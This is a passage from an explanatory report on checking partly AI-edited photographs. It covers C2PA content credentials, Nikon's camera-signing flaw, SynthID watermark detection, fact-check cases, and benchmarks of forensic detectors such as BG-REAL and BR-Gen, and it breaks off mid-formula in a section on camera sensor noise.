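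The standard still allows vague records, because its list of actions includes "unknown" for cases where the software cannot specify what happened. C2PA's main response is its 2026 white paper, under which at least one action or ingredient should have a source type after an AI modification, along with the time and the name of the software. The paper also describes a newer assertion that can identify the model and how closely a human supervised it. However, the paper is only guidance, and the specification takes precedence where the two differ. Version 2.2 of the specification requires a source type when software creates new content but makes it optional for later edits.

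Photoshop users have more recently complained of the opposite fault. A post in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports* (2026) objected that every exported file now had credentials naming Firefly, Adobe's AI model, whether or not the user had used AI. A volunteer expert on the forum replied that some ordinary tools can use Firefly, and that the mark stays in the file even if the user later deletes the generated content. If that is right, a photograph with no generated region could still have an AI entry in its history.

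Other edits leave no entry because they involve no generative AI. CAPA's list of Photoshop tools that add no credentials includes the Clone Stamp, which paints over one part of a picture with another, and Sky Replacement, which swaps in a different sky. Adobe's marketing software likewise creates no credentials when a user combines two uploaded photographs and neither has a generative AI action in its history.

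That policy makes sense if the aim is to label AI content, and Adobe says the records help it meet new transparency laws. It makes less sense as protection against false pictures, because pasting the car onto a real photograph of a junction produces the same false claim as generating the junction, but might leave no record.

Many AI tools don't take part either. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labelling. Tools that do take part can also lose a picture's earlier credentials. In *Generative Fill overwrites content credentials*, Heigl (2024) reported that Adobe's Firefly web tool replaced a picture's existing credentials with its own, whereas Photoshop added a new entry to the old ones. For a partial edit, replacing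 the credentials would remove the evidence that part of the picture began as a camera photograph.

C2PA advises against removing or replacing an existing record, but accepts some exceptions, such as a publisher that wants to keep only its own information. It also provides two signals that can help readers recognize an incomplete history, though neither recovers the missing edits. An editor can declare that its list of actions is complete, and without that declaration a reader may assume that other edits took place. An ingredient with no manifest gets the status "unknown provenance", which marks where the documented history begins.

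### A valid signature on a false picture

A signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. Adobe tells users to trust a credential as much as they would trust the app or device that recorded it. Signing in the camera seems safest because it happens at the moment of capture, before anyone can edit the picture, but it depends on the camera signing correctly, as Nikon discovered in 2025.

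On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III camera its first product to support its Authenticity Service. The service used the C2PA standard and was aimed mainly at news organisations and others who need their pictures to be trusted. Within days, a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service.

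PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then got his camera to sign a wholly AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, and how the signature passed validation. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one. The camera had put a genuine signature on a false record of a scene no lens had captured, without anyone breaking the cryptography.

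Cameras kept signing pictures after Nikon suspended the service, because each camera kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued and emailed users that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid as proof of origin. This was necessary, but it also took that proof away from photographers who had used the camera honestly.

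Revocation works only if someone checks for it. C2PA's software included code for this check, but according to Horshack the available checking tools did not use it by default. His forged images failed when he switched the check on but otherwise still passed, and heise online's *Photo news* also noted that other checking sites continued to accept them. Horshack asked the maintainers of the main open-source tool to make the check automatic, and he thought Nikon had done everything it could.

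C2PA's January 2026 specification requires checking software to try to find out whether a signer's certificate is still valid. The attempt can fail, for instance when a computer is offline, so a careful investigator should confirm that the check ran. The specification also directs developers to hide information from an invalid manifest or display it only with a warning. Nikon's service was still disabled in late August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

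Sony states in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that its cameras can also verify that they photographed a real, three-dimensional subject rather than a flat image on a screen. This protects against someone photographing the finished junction picture on a monitor. It would not expose a staged crash between two real cars, because the photograph itself would be genuine.

### Checking the credential against the watermark

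A picture can have a valid credential and an AI watermark that contradict each other. The credential might list only human edits while the watermark indicates that an AI model produced or processed the pixels. Both can pass verification because neither check uses the other's result. As of early 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared the two.

In a proposed joint check, software first establishes whether the picture has a valid credential and whether that credential discloses AI, then looks for a watermark. If both indicate AI, they agree. If the watermark indicates AI but the credential does not disclose it, the software flags a contradiction. In a test on 3,500 images, including compressed, cropped and screenshot-like versions, the method sorted every one correctly.

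The result shows that the comparison is easy once software can read both signals. It doesn't show how well the method would work on partial edits, because the researchers used 500 wholly generated images and added a watermark they chose themselves. For the junction picture, an accurate credential would describe a photograph edited with AI, and a watermark from the editor would match it. The check would be most useful if the credential described only manual changes. It would find nothing wrong if the owner had pasted the car onto a real photograph of a junction, since neither signal would indicate AI.

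A contradiction also doesn't prove fraud. A photographer who removed a lamp post with an AI tool and then finished the picture in software that recorded only manual changes could trigger the same warning as a forger. C2PA's guidance also includes a safeguard against watermarks copied from one picture to another. The signer can store a fingerprint of the picture in its manifest, and anyone who reaches that manifest through a watermark can compare the fingerprint with the picture they have. If they don't match, someone has altered the picture or attached the wrong history to it.

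## What a watermark says about a partly generated image

When an upload or a screenshot removes a picture's manifest, a watermark may be the only remaining record of AI use, because it sits in the pixels, but it contains far less information than the manifest. If a verification tool finds SynthID in the junction picture, its result will be the same whether the owner used AI to invent the crash or only to blur a neighbour's number plate.

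### How software adds and reads the mark

SynthID for images uses two neural networks, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain. An encoder makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and a decoder scores how likely it is that a picture contains those changes. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains them with roughly this goal:

minimise the average of: loss(g(t(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(t(x)), unmarked)

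while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

- x is a picture, and f(x) is the same picture after the encoder has marked it.
- t is a random everyday change, such as cropping, compression or a colour filter.
- g is the decoder, and the loss is its penalty for a wrong answer.
- d measures the visible difference between the two pictures, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

The first penalty applies when the decoder misses a mark, and the second when it finds one in an unmarked picture. The limit on d keeps the mark invisible but also weak. Gowal and colleagues tested their watermark on thirty ordinary transformations. They also made it robust to simple attacks that redraw the picture with an autoencoder, so a mark from one edit could survive a later edit in another company's software.

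The training goal does not depend on how a picture was made. Google DeepMind chose this design so that one watermark could serve all of Google's image models, including future ones. The encoder needs no prompt, mask or original photograph. If an editing app passes the whole junction picture through the encoder, it marks the car as well as the road, so the watermark covers more than the generated region.

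An app could instead mark only the pixels it generates, and Google Photos may do this. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that some AI edits, such as a colour change to a small flower in the background, may be too small for SynthID to label and detect. The size of the edit shouldn't matter much if the app marks the entire picture, although Google may simply leave tiny edits unmarked.

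To turn a score into a verdict, the software compares it with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of unmarked pictures in the comparison set. Suppose n is 9,999 and four of those pictures score at least as high as the junction picture. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, and a tool that accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% would report a watermark. A similar comparison with marked pictures lets the software abstain when the score is inconclusive, as it could easily be if only a small area carries the mark.

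The watermark can also hold a short message. The version Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512 × 512 pixel picture, and a company could use them to tell its customers apart. In principle, 64 of those bits could record which squares of an 8 × 8 grid an editor had changed. But cropping the picture would shift the grid, and recording the changes would leave fewer bits for other uses.

### Why a small marked area gives a weak signal

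For a watermark much simpler than SynthID, one can calculate how the size of the marked area affects the score. This simpler watermark is only an illustration and does not show how SynthID is designed.

The encoder gives each pixel a secret value of +1 or −1, chosen at random, then marks the picture by very slightly brightening the +1 pixels and darkening the −1 pixels. To read the mark, the detector subtracts the predictable part of the picture, multiplies what is left at each pixel by that pixel's secret value, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative results mostly cancel out, but each marked pixel raises the total slightly on average.

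Scale the leftover noise so that it has a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, and let μ be the average push from a marked pixel. Across N pixels, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √N. A mark on a fraction f of the pixels adds fNμ to the total, so the expected score, in standard deviations, is:

fNμ / √N = f√N·μ

For a picture of a million pixels with μ = 0.01, √N is 1,000 and a full mark scores 10. Suppose that the detector reports a watermark above 3.09, a score that an unmarked picture exceeds about once in a thousand tests:

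| What the detector tests | Expected score | Chance of finding the mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture, all of it marked | 10 | almost 100% |
| Whole picture, 40% of it marked | 4 | 82% |
| Whole picture, 10% of it marked | 1 | 2% |
| Only the marked 10% | 3.2 | 53% |

In the last row, N falls to 100,000, so √N is about 316 and the score is 3.2. The unmarked nine-tenths of the picture added noise but no signal, so the detector does better without them. This is the argument for localised watermarks, which software can look for in one part of a picture at a time.

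Whoever runs the detector doesn't know in advance which tenth of the picture to test. If the detector divides the picture into ten equal tiles and tests each one, it has ten chances of a false alarm, and its threshold must rise to about 3.7 to keep the overall rate at 0.1%. Its chance of finding a mark that fills one tile is then 29%, still far better than 2%. But if the mark falls half in one tile and half in another, each tile scores only about 1.6 and the detector will usually miss it.

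The score for the whole picture can't measure the size of an edit either, because it depends only on f multiplied by μ. A score of 4 could come from a picture with a full-strength mark on 40% of its area, or from a picture marked all over in which compression had weakened the mark to 40% of its strength.

### Mapping the mark

*Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) presents a method whose extractor decides for every pixel whether it carries the mark. The paper tests this by pasting marked rectangles of various sizes into the centre of unmarked photographs. A second version of the test also crops each picture to its upper-left quarter and enlarges that quarter to the original size.

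The resulting maps were scored by mean intersection over union. For the marked pixels, this measure divides the area where the map and the truth overlap by the total area that either covers. It does the same for the unmarked pixels and averages the two results. The extractor mapped both kinds of pixel accurately, even after cropping, until the marked area reached 95% of the picture. It then tended to classify every pixel as marked. Such a map is correct for 95% of the pixels but scores only 47.5%, the average of 95% for the marked area and zero for the unmarked area. EditGuard, the only other method in the comparison, did worse overall and failed when images were cropped.

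The failure at 95% is a problem for replaced settings. If an AI editor marked only what it generated, and the car took up 5% of the junction picture, the map might show the car as generated too. A dent added to a door should be easier to map, because it is a small marked area in a mostly unmarked picture. Real edits also have irregular, feathered edges, so tests on clean rectangles probably overstate the method's accuracy.

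*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) describes a later method, MaskMark, whose decoder has a separate part just for finding which pixels carry the mark. The paper contrasts this with an older approach that puts two watermarks into the original picture, an ownership message and a fragile pattern. Later edits break the pattern, and the breaks show where the picture was changed.

The older approach could suit a camera maker or a news agency, because it doesn't rely on the forger's software to add a mark. It should even reveal a wrecked car pasted in from another real photograph. But many AI editors redraw the whole picture, which might break the pattern on the genuine car too. The two watermarks can also differ in how well they survive, so an intact pattern doesn't guarantee that the ownership message is still readable.

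### What Google's and OpenAI's tools report

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). By then more than 180 billion pieces of content carried the watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google's count in May 2025 was just over 10 billion. Part of the growth comes from partners such as OpenAI, which began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

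Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, says that a detected watermark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the image. The app can also give an unclear result, and one reason the page lists is "Likely too small an edit". Gemini identifies the parts of a video where it found the watermark, but the page doesn't mention it doing this for photographs.

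For images, the SynthID Detector "indicates areas where a watermark is most likely", as Kohli (2025) wrote in *SynthID Detector* when Google first showed the site to testers. Simons (2026) repeated this description in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* when the site opened to the public. The highlighted area shows where the watermark is, so it matches the generated region only if the editing app left the rest of the picture unmarked.

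OpenAI's verification tool doesn't show which part of an image was generated. It checks whether OpenAI's tools "processed" a file, and according to the help page, a positive result means the content was "generated by, or exported from" those tools. OpenAI says the result doesn't confirm that the content is accurate, unedited or in the right context. The sample response for developers in OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists each signal as detected or not detected and has fields for the model and the date, but none for the edited area.

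| Tool | Whose marks it reads | Meaning of a positive result | Location of the mark in a photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app | Google's | Google AI created or edited all or part of it | None described |
| SynthID Detector | Google's and those of partners, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | AI from Google or a partner created or edited it | Highlights the likeliest areas |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI's | OpenAI's tools generated, exported or processed it | None |

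Whether a check finds a watermark depends on the tool. A claims handler who checks the junction picture only in Gemini will miss a mark from OpenAI. Google's help page also overstates what a negative result means. It says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but elsewhere it says that small edits may carry no detectable mark and that repeated alterations can remove one. OpenAI is more careful and draws no conclusion when its tool finds nothing.

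### Ro Khanna's family photograph

On 28 November 2026, Ro Khanna, a US congressman from California, posted a photograph of himself and his father watching the Michigan–Ohio State football game on television. The photograph contained a SynthID watermark. When people asked about it, he replied the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the picture for privacy. He posted what he called the original, with just those photos blocked out, and added that "the vent is really like that". Presumably viewers had taken an odd-looking vent for an AI mistake.

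Lead Stories' fact check *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (1 December 2026) tested both versions of the photo. OpenAI's tool found SynthID in the first but not the second. Hive's detector also rated the second version as unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

These results fit Khanna's account but don't prove it, because a missing watermark is weak evidence and detectors make mistakes. The most useful evidence is probably Lead Stories' comparison of the two versions, placed one above the other. Khanna is the only source for the reason for the edit, although nothing in the fact check contradicts him.

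Khanna's blurring may have changed more than he intended. OpenAI's image editors redraw the whole picture, so if he used one in the ordinary way, the faces, the television and the vent in his first post may all have been redrawn. The picture would still have correctly shown his followers what mattered to them, that he was watching that game with his father. Even Lead Stories wrote that the watermark indicated an image "created" with OpenAI's tools, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes on its verification page.

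### A bombed base and a pair of portraits

The same kind of watermark appeared in an almost entirely false picture. In April 2026, social media users shared an aerial image of burning buildings in a desert, saying it showed the latest status of a US base in Kuwait. Iran had recently attacked Ali Al Salem Air Base there. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports that the image contained SynthID, but that a watermark can't show whether AI generated a new image or modified an existing one.

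Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore compared the image with satellite pictures. Ali Al Salem was much larger than the place in the image, and the buildings didn't match those at three other US bases in Kuwait or at a port where a drone had killed American personnel. Full Fact concluded that this mismatch suggested the whole image was generated. The mismatch doesn't prove it, because a real aerial photograph of some other site with generated fires added would also have failed to match. Either way, the satellite pictures showed that the caption was false, which the watermark alone could not have shown.

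Sometimes a clear border separates the true and false parts of a picture. In September 2026, an X user posted portraits of Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner side by side to argue that they looked alike. Lead Stories' *FAKE Caitlyn Jenner Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison* (2026) traced the Trump portrait to a Reuters photograph taken at Washington National Cathedral in January 2025. Lead Stories overlaid the two in Photoshop and found that the posted version differed only in cropping, slight blurring and stronger colours. The Jenner portrait had OpenAI's watermark, and an image search turned up no original photograph.

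A checker can separate two portraits by cropping, and Google's help page advises against uploading a collage of several images. In the simple correlation example, a picture with one fully marked half would score 5. After cropping, the marked half would score about 7.1 and the other half about 0. Cropping is harder with the junction picture, because the checker must already know that the car is the genuine part. Even then, the car may carry the mark if the editing app marked the whole picture.

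### How a small edit can discredit a true photograph

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could save a copy, ask an AI editor to remove a speck of dust, and post the result for others to test. The tools would correctly report a watermark, and many people would conclude that the event never happened. The owner could respond by publishing the unmarked original, as Khanna more or less did, but a witness who had deleted the original or only received a copy would find it harder to show that the photograph was genuine.

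Watermarks may become weaker evidence of deception as ordinary software adds more of them, even if they still accurately show that AI was used. With iOS 27.2, Apple began adding invisible watermarks to images that people generate or edit with AI on an iPhone, according to Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple among the companies whose marks the SynthID Detector will soon read. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 deceptive pictures circulate among 1,000 honest ones, and that all 10 have watermarks. If 5% of the honest pictures also have watermarks, 10 of the 60 marked pictures are deceptive, or 17%. If that share rises to 30%, only 10 of the 310 marked pictures are deceptive, or about 3%.

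Tools can also give wrong results. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong. But people don't always know when an app has used AI on their photographs, so some of the denials may have been mistaken.

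Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026), a report led by the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, studied signed credentials, watermarks and fingerprints together. According to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), the report warns that no single technology can reliably tell AI-generated content from authentic media, and that relying more heavily on any one of them risks misleading the public. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* describes the aim as helping people determine whether a camera captured what they see or AI tools generated or modified it. That distinction is part of the difficulty with a photograph like Khanna's, because both were true of it. Content Credentials could have recorded the blurring as an edit if they had survived the upload.

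An attacker might also try to forge a watermark on a photograph that no AI tool has touched. Gowal and colleagues make this harder by tying each watermark to the content of its image, so that copying it onto another image should fail. They also suggest checking a watermarked image against stored fingerprints of images that the AI service produced. Neither defence would stop someone who uploads a real photograph to the service and asks for a trivial change, because the watermark would be genuine and the fingerprint would match.

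## What forensic detectors respond to

If the junction picture has no manifest or watermark, an investigator can examine only its pixels. A detector gives the picture a score, and a localiser is a detector that also maps the pixels it classes as changed. Both rely on traces that processing leaves in an image, but apps leave similar traces in genuine photographs when they resize them, correct their colours or reduce their noise. A high score could therefore mean that somebody replaced the driveway, or only that an app processed the photograph.

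BG-REAL, a benchmark that Uluirmak and Kurban released in July 2026, tests whether detectors can tell these two situations apart. It contains 25,624 images made from 2,485 photographs with a prominent subject. The researchers edited the photographs in five ways: pasting the subject onto another real photograph, pasting it and then harmonising the colours, generating a new background, relighting the subject against a generated background, and adding or removing a single object behind the subject.

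### Controls that share the processing

Each kind of edit in BG-REAL has a matched control, an unedited image that has been through the same processing. For example, to edit a photograph of a car in a driveway, the software uses a model to generate a junction as the background, then restores the original car. To make the control, it passes the photograph through the same model's autoencoder and restores the car in the same way. The control still shows the driveway, but its background has the same kind of autoencoder trace as the generated junction.

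Two detectors might give these versions the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Version | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched photograph of the driveway | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Control: same driveway after an autoencoder round trip | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Edited: driveway replaced by a junction | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The middle row shows that detector A responds to the replaced background and detector B to the autoencoder. Without that row, the detectors would look equally good.

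File format can skew a test in the same way. In the first release of BG-REAL, the untouched photographs were saved in a lossless format, while the controls and most of the edited images were JPEGs. A simple classifier using only file properties, such as format and size, flagged 29.8% of the untouched photographs and all of the controls. Uluirmak and Kurban had earlier interpreted some of this difference as sensitivity to processing. In the current release, every version of a photograph has the same format and JPEG quality. The same classifier now flags 88.9% of untouched photographs and 89.8% of controls, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

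### Scores before and after training

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random edited image above a random unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the main test set, seven existing detectors that had not been trained on BG-REAL scored between 0.504 and 0.745.

Those scores are too low for practical use. With thresholds chosen on separate validation images, four of the seven detectors flagged almost every picture, edited or not. A more balanced threshold cut the share of unedited images flagged to between 7% and 29%, but the detectors then caught only 21% to 67% of the edits.

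The controls help explain the failures. TruFor, a localiser that combines visible content with a learned noise fingerprint, separated subjects pasted onto real photographs from their controls with an AUROC of 0.914, but scored only 0.587 when the backgrounds were generated. It had been trained to recognise pasted edges, which helped little with generated backgrounds.

B-Free, a detector of AI-generated images, had the best overall score but behaved much like detector B in the table. It flagged 35% of untouched photographs and 94% of the autoencoder controls. When the edit was a single object, its AUROC against those controls was 0.113, far worse than guessing. B-Free scored a random unedited control as more likely to be generated than a random edited picture about 89% of the time, because the autoencoder had processed the control's whole background, while the edit had changed only a small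 area.

Training on BG-REAL raised the score of Mesorch, a localiser, from 0.742 to 0.946, and to 0.952 when the training also rewarded it for scoring edited images above their controls. The strongest detectors also scored above 0.95 against the controls on whole-background edits made with the generators used in training, so they had learned to recognise more than the processing.

They did less well on other edits:

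| Edited images compared with their own controls | AUROC of trained Mesorch |
| --- | --- |
| Background generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, used in training | 0.973 |
| Background generated by Kandinsky 2.2, not used in training | 0.993 |
| Background generated by SDXL, not used in training | 0.869 |
| Background generated by FLUX.1 Fill, not used in training | 0.840 |
| One object added or removed | 0.777 |

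The detector had not been trained on Kandinsky's edits either, yet they were the easiest to detect, so edits from an unfamiliar generator are not always harder to detect. The low score for single objects matters for edits that add signs of an event, such as a dent in a door. Training with the controls raised that score to 0.860, the method's clearest benefit for Mesorch.

The test leaves out commercial editors and skilled manual work. Some of its composites are also less natural, which makes them easier to detect than a careful forgery.

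### Why localisers mark the genuine subject

Before training on BG-REAL, the localisers tended to mark the wrong part of the picture. Uluirmak and Kurban compared each map with the true edited area using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect map, 0 for a random one and −1 for an exact inversion. All six localisers scored below zero, and the lowest scored −0.42. In the junction picture, they would probably highlight the car, which is the only real part.

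The mistake follows from how people usually train these programs. In most training examples, somebody has pasted a fairly small object into a large, genuine photograph, so the program learns to mark an object whose traces differ from those of its surroundings. A replaced setting creates the same kind of boundary, but the object is genuine and the surroundings are fabricated, so the program marks the genuine part.

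A difference in noise or compression across the car's outline is evidence that the car and the road have different origins, but it does not show which came from the original photograph. The localiser uses an assumption from its training to choose between them, and an investigator who treats its map as a direct observation adopts that assumption too. Separate verdicts on the subject and the setting would be more useful for a partly true picture. In *TruEye*, Barot and Lin (2026) present a detector along these lines for photographs of people, with a category for a real person placed in a real scene where they never were.

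After training on BG-REAL, the localisers marked the background correctly, but this is weak evidence that they detect forensic traces. When the whole background has been replaced, the edited area is everything except the subject, so any program that can outline the subject, such as a car, can mark the edit without examining those traces.

Uluirmak and Kurban demonstrated this with a baseline that marked everything outside the subject's known outline. They scored it with F1, which for a map is:

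F1 = 2 × correctly marked area / (marked area + truly edited area)

The baseline scored a perfect 1 on every kind of whole-background edit, but it also marked the background of every genuine photograph as edited. With those false alarms counted, it scored 0.621 over the whole test set, compared with 0.940 for trained Mesorch. On single-object edits, where the subject's outline gives no clue, the baseline scored 0.080 and the best trained detector 0.436.

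When a photograph's setting has been replaced, the hard part is establishing that someone replaced it, and a precise map marking the road and sky as generated adds little. The map matters much more when an event has been added, because the edit's location distinguishes a generated dent from a real scratch beside it. Detectors are weakest at locating these added events.

### Detectors that depend on the autoencoder trace

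B-Free's reaction to the controls fits a wider pattern. Nebioglu and colleagues found that many detectors respond mainly to the trace the autoencoder leaves across an inpainted image. When the unedited areas lack that trace, most of these detectors fail, even though the generated content is identical. Their test used 30,000 edited images, or 1,000 for each commercial service, and an equal number of real photographs, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

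| Detector | Trace across the whole image | No trace in unedited areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive, commercial | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine, commercial | 92.6% | 55.5% |

The failures are easy to overlook because nearly all of them are missed edits. Hive caught 83.4% of the edited images in the first condition and 10.2% in the second. Of the images it flagged in the second condition, 94.4% had been edited, so someone who checked only those would think it worked well. Hive's clean result for the second version of Ro Khanna's family photograph is therefore weak evidence against a small edit.

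The same dependence causes false alarms. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of ordinary photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only been through an autoencoder and contained nothing generated. A genuine photograph could be flagged for the same reason if the photographer's software uses an autoencoder to reduce noise.

Most of the edits in this study were small. The median edit covered about 4% of the image, which resembles a dent in a door far more than a new junction. Results by size show how much this matters. These are the shares of edited images that B-Free caught:

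| Edited share of the image | Trace across the whole image | No trace in unedited areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

The generated region is identical in both columns, so the size of the edit cannot explain the 44-point gap in the first row. The gap almost disappears in the last row because the generated region there is large enough to supply the trace by itself.

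A replaced setting usually belongs in that last row. If the car fills a fifth of the junction picture, the model generated the other four-fifths, and B-Free would probably flag the picture even if every pixel of the car were intact. The drop to near guessing therefore applies to added events but generally not to replaced settings. These figures cover only B-Free, the strongest detector in the study, and other detectors may need a larger generated region.

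The same weakness carries over to replaced backgrounds. In BG-REAL, B-Free separated images with whole backgrounds generated by SDXL, Kandinsky and FLUX from untouched photographs with AUROCs between 0.92 and 1.00. The AUROCs fell to between 0.77 and 0.88 when the comparison images were controls, photographs that had only been passed through an autoencoder. B-Free can therefore detect a replaced background from autoencoder traces, which many honest pictures also contain.

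More training has helped only a little. Nebioglu and colleagues trained a detector on equal numbers of images with the trace throughout and images without it in the unedited areas. It reached 88.8% accuracy on the first kind and 68.1% on the second. On images of the second kind edited with FLUX.1, which the training had not included, accuracy was 57.8%. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy by only about 7.5 percentage points, so the researchers think detectors need a different design, such as one that judges each patch of the image separately.

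### Generated skies, grounds and backgrounds

Many collections of edited images contain mainly changed objects, so detectors get little training on edited scenery. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zooming In on Fakes*, built the BR-Gen dataset to test that gap. They used five inpainting methods to make 150,000 edited images from 15,000 real photographs. Some edits replaced an area such as the sky, the ground, a wall or grass, while others replaced everything around an object.

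The best of ten released detectors, FatFormer, correctly classified 98.9% of the real photographs as real but caught only 33.1% of the edited ones. It caught 34.9% of edits to whole backgrounds and 31.0% of edits to single areas such as sky. None of the localisers produced a useful map of the edited areas. Their best intersection over union, which measures how well the marked and edited areas overlap, was 0.052 out of 1.

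The localiser SparseViT missed about 80% of the edits in BR-Gen but flagged almost every picture in BG-REAL, including the genuine ones. The difference probably comes largely from the thresholds. For BR-Gen, Cai and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. For BG-REAL, Uluirmak and Kurban chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on validation images, and because 55% of those images were edited, a detector with poor scores did best by flagging everything. SparseViT's scores for real and edited images overlap too much for either threshold to separate them well.

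Training on BR-Gen raised FatFormer's detection rate to 93.5% and SparseViT's overlap score to 0.824. The researchers' new detector reached 95.3% and 0.907 on the same measures. These scores may overstate how well the detectors recognize edits. BR-Gen has no matched controls, so a trained detector may have learned to recognize the processing as well as the edit. When the whole background is edited, part of the overlap score must also come from outlining the subject.

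The training images also came from the same generators as the test images. When Cai and colleagues trained FatFormer only on edits by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, it detected 41.2% of the edits by diffusion models. When they trained it on diffusion edits instead, it detected 72.5% of the GAN edits. An investigator rarely knows which generator a forger used, so these lower figures are probably a better guide to casework than 93.5%.

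### Redrawn pictures and newer generators

In TGIF2, the collection of inpainted images by Mareen and colleagues, three localisers coped well with edits that kept the original pixels outside the edited area and failed on fully redrawn pictures. The table gives their average F1 for edits to whole objects:

| Localiser | Original pixels kept | Whole picture redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.04 |
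| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.20 |

CAT-Net responds to differences in JPEG compression history. An inserted object has a different history from the photograph around it, but after a model redraws the whole picture, every part has the same history and the boundary between the object and its surroundings disappears.

Detectors that score a whole image show the reverse pattern. They do well on redrawn pictures, which have generator traces everywhere, but failed so consistently on the other kind that Mareen and colleagues did not report those scores. It therefore makes sense to run both types of tool, since each catches edits that the other tends to miss. CAT-Net's good result may not extend to replaced settings, though, because the objects in TGIF2 were fairly small. Uluirmak and Kurban could not get CAT-Net to run, so BG-REAL doesn't show whether it would mark the road or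 the car.

Whole-image detectors did worse on the FLUX.1 models than on the older Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. Of the 17 detectors that Mareen and colleagues tested, eleven scored above 0.8 AUROC on at least one of the older models, but only four of those did so on all three versions of FLUX.1. On object edits, B-Free's AUROC fell from 1.00 to between 0.85 and 0.88.

Localisers can learn to find edits in redrawn pictures. After training on such pictures, TruFor averaged an F1 of 0.78 on them. Edits made with FLUX.1 were easier to locate, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.87 on object edits, compared with 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 2. Mareen and colleagues found no evidence that differences in image quality explained this gap. Performance also depended on which generator was used in training. After training on FLUX.1 alone, MMFusion scored 0.89 on one version of FLUX.1 but 0.10 on Stable Diffusion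 2.

Training can also make a localiser mark whatever looks important. In one TGIF2 picture, a model had altered a sign behind a tennis player. A version of TruFor trained only on object edits missed the sign and marked the player's unedited racket. This resembles the reversed maps in BG-REAL, and in an insurance claim the same error could cause a genuine car to be marked as edited. Adding edits at random positions to the training data reduced the problem.

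None of these benchmarks includes the OpenAI or Google editors in common use in late 2026. This evidence suggests that whole-image detectors would work better than untrained localisers on the editors that redraw the whole picture, but tests on Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 don't establish the error rates for these editors.

### What later processing removes

An edited photograph has usually been degraded by the time it reaches an investigator. *GIM*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, measured how ordinary degradation affects models trained on undegraded images of edited objects. JPEG compression cut detection accuracy from 91.3% to 83.1%, and downsampling cut it to 88.3%. Blurring barely changed detection accuracy, at 90.9%, but it made the models worse at locating the edit, with F1 falling from 0.529 to 0.401. A detector can therefore still flag a degraded picture as edited even when it locates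 the edit less accurately.

AI enhancement does more damage than ordinary resizing. Mareen and colleagues tested super-resolution, in which a model enlarges a picture and invents plausible fine detail. It lowered the F1 scores of the three best localisers by 0.51 to 0.80, while ordinary enlargement and reduction lowered them by 0.02 to 0.11 on average. The effect on whole-image detectors varied. PatchCraft's AUROC fell from 0.95 to about 0.5, B-Free's fell by less than 0.1, and one detector trained on images collected from the internet improved.

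People use super-resolution to sharpen old or blurry photographs, so its traces are not a sign of bad intent. But if somebody has enhanced a picture this way, an empty map from a localiser is very weak evidence that the picture has not been tampered with.

### Camera sensor noise

Two older kinds of evidence don't depend on recognising a particular generator. The first is the camera's fixed sensor pattern, which Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan proposed using for identification in 2006. A simple model of one pixel is:

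recorded brightness = true brightness × (1 + k) + random noise

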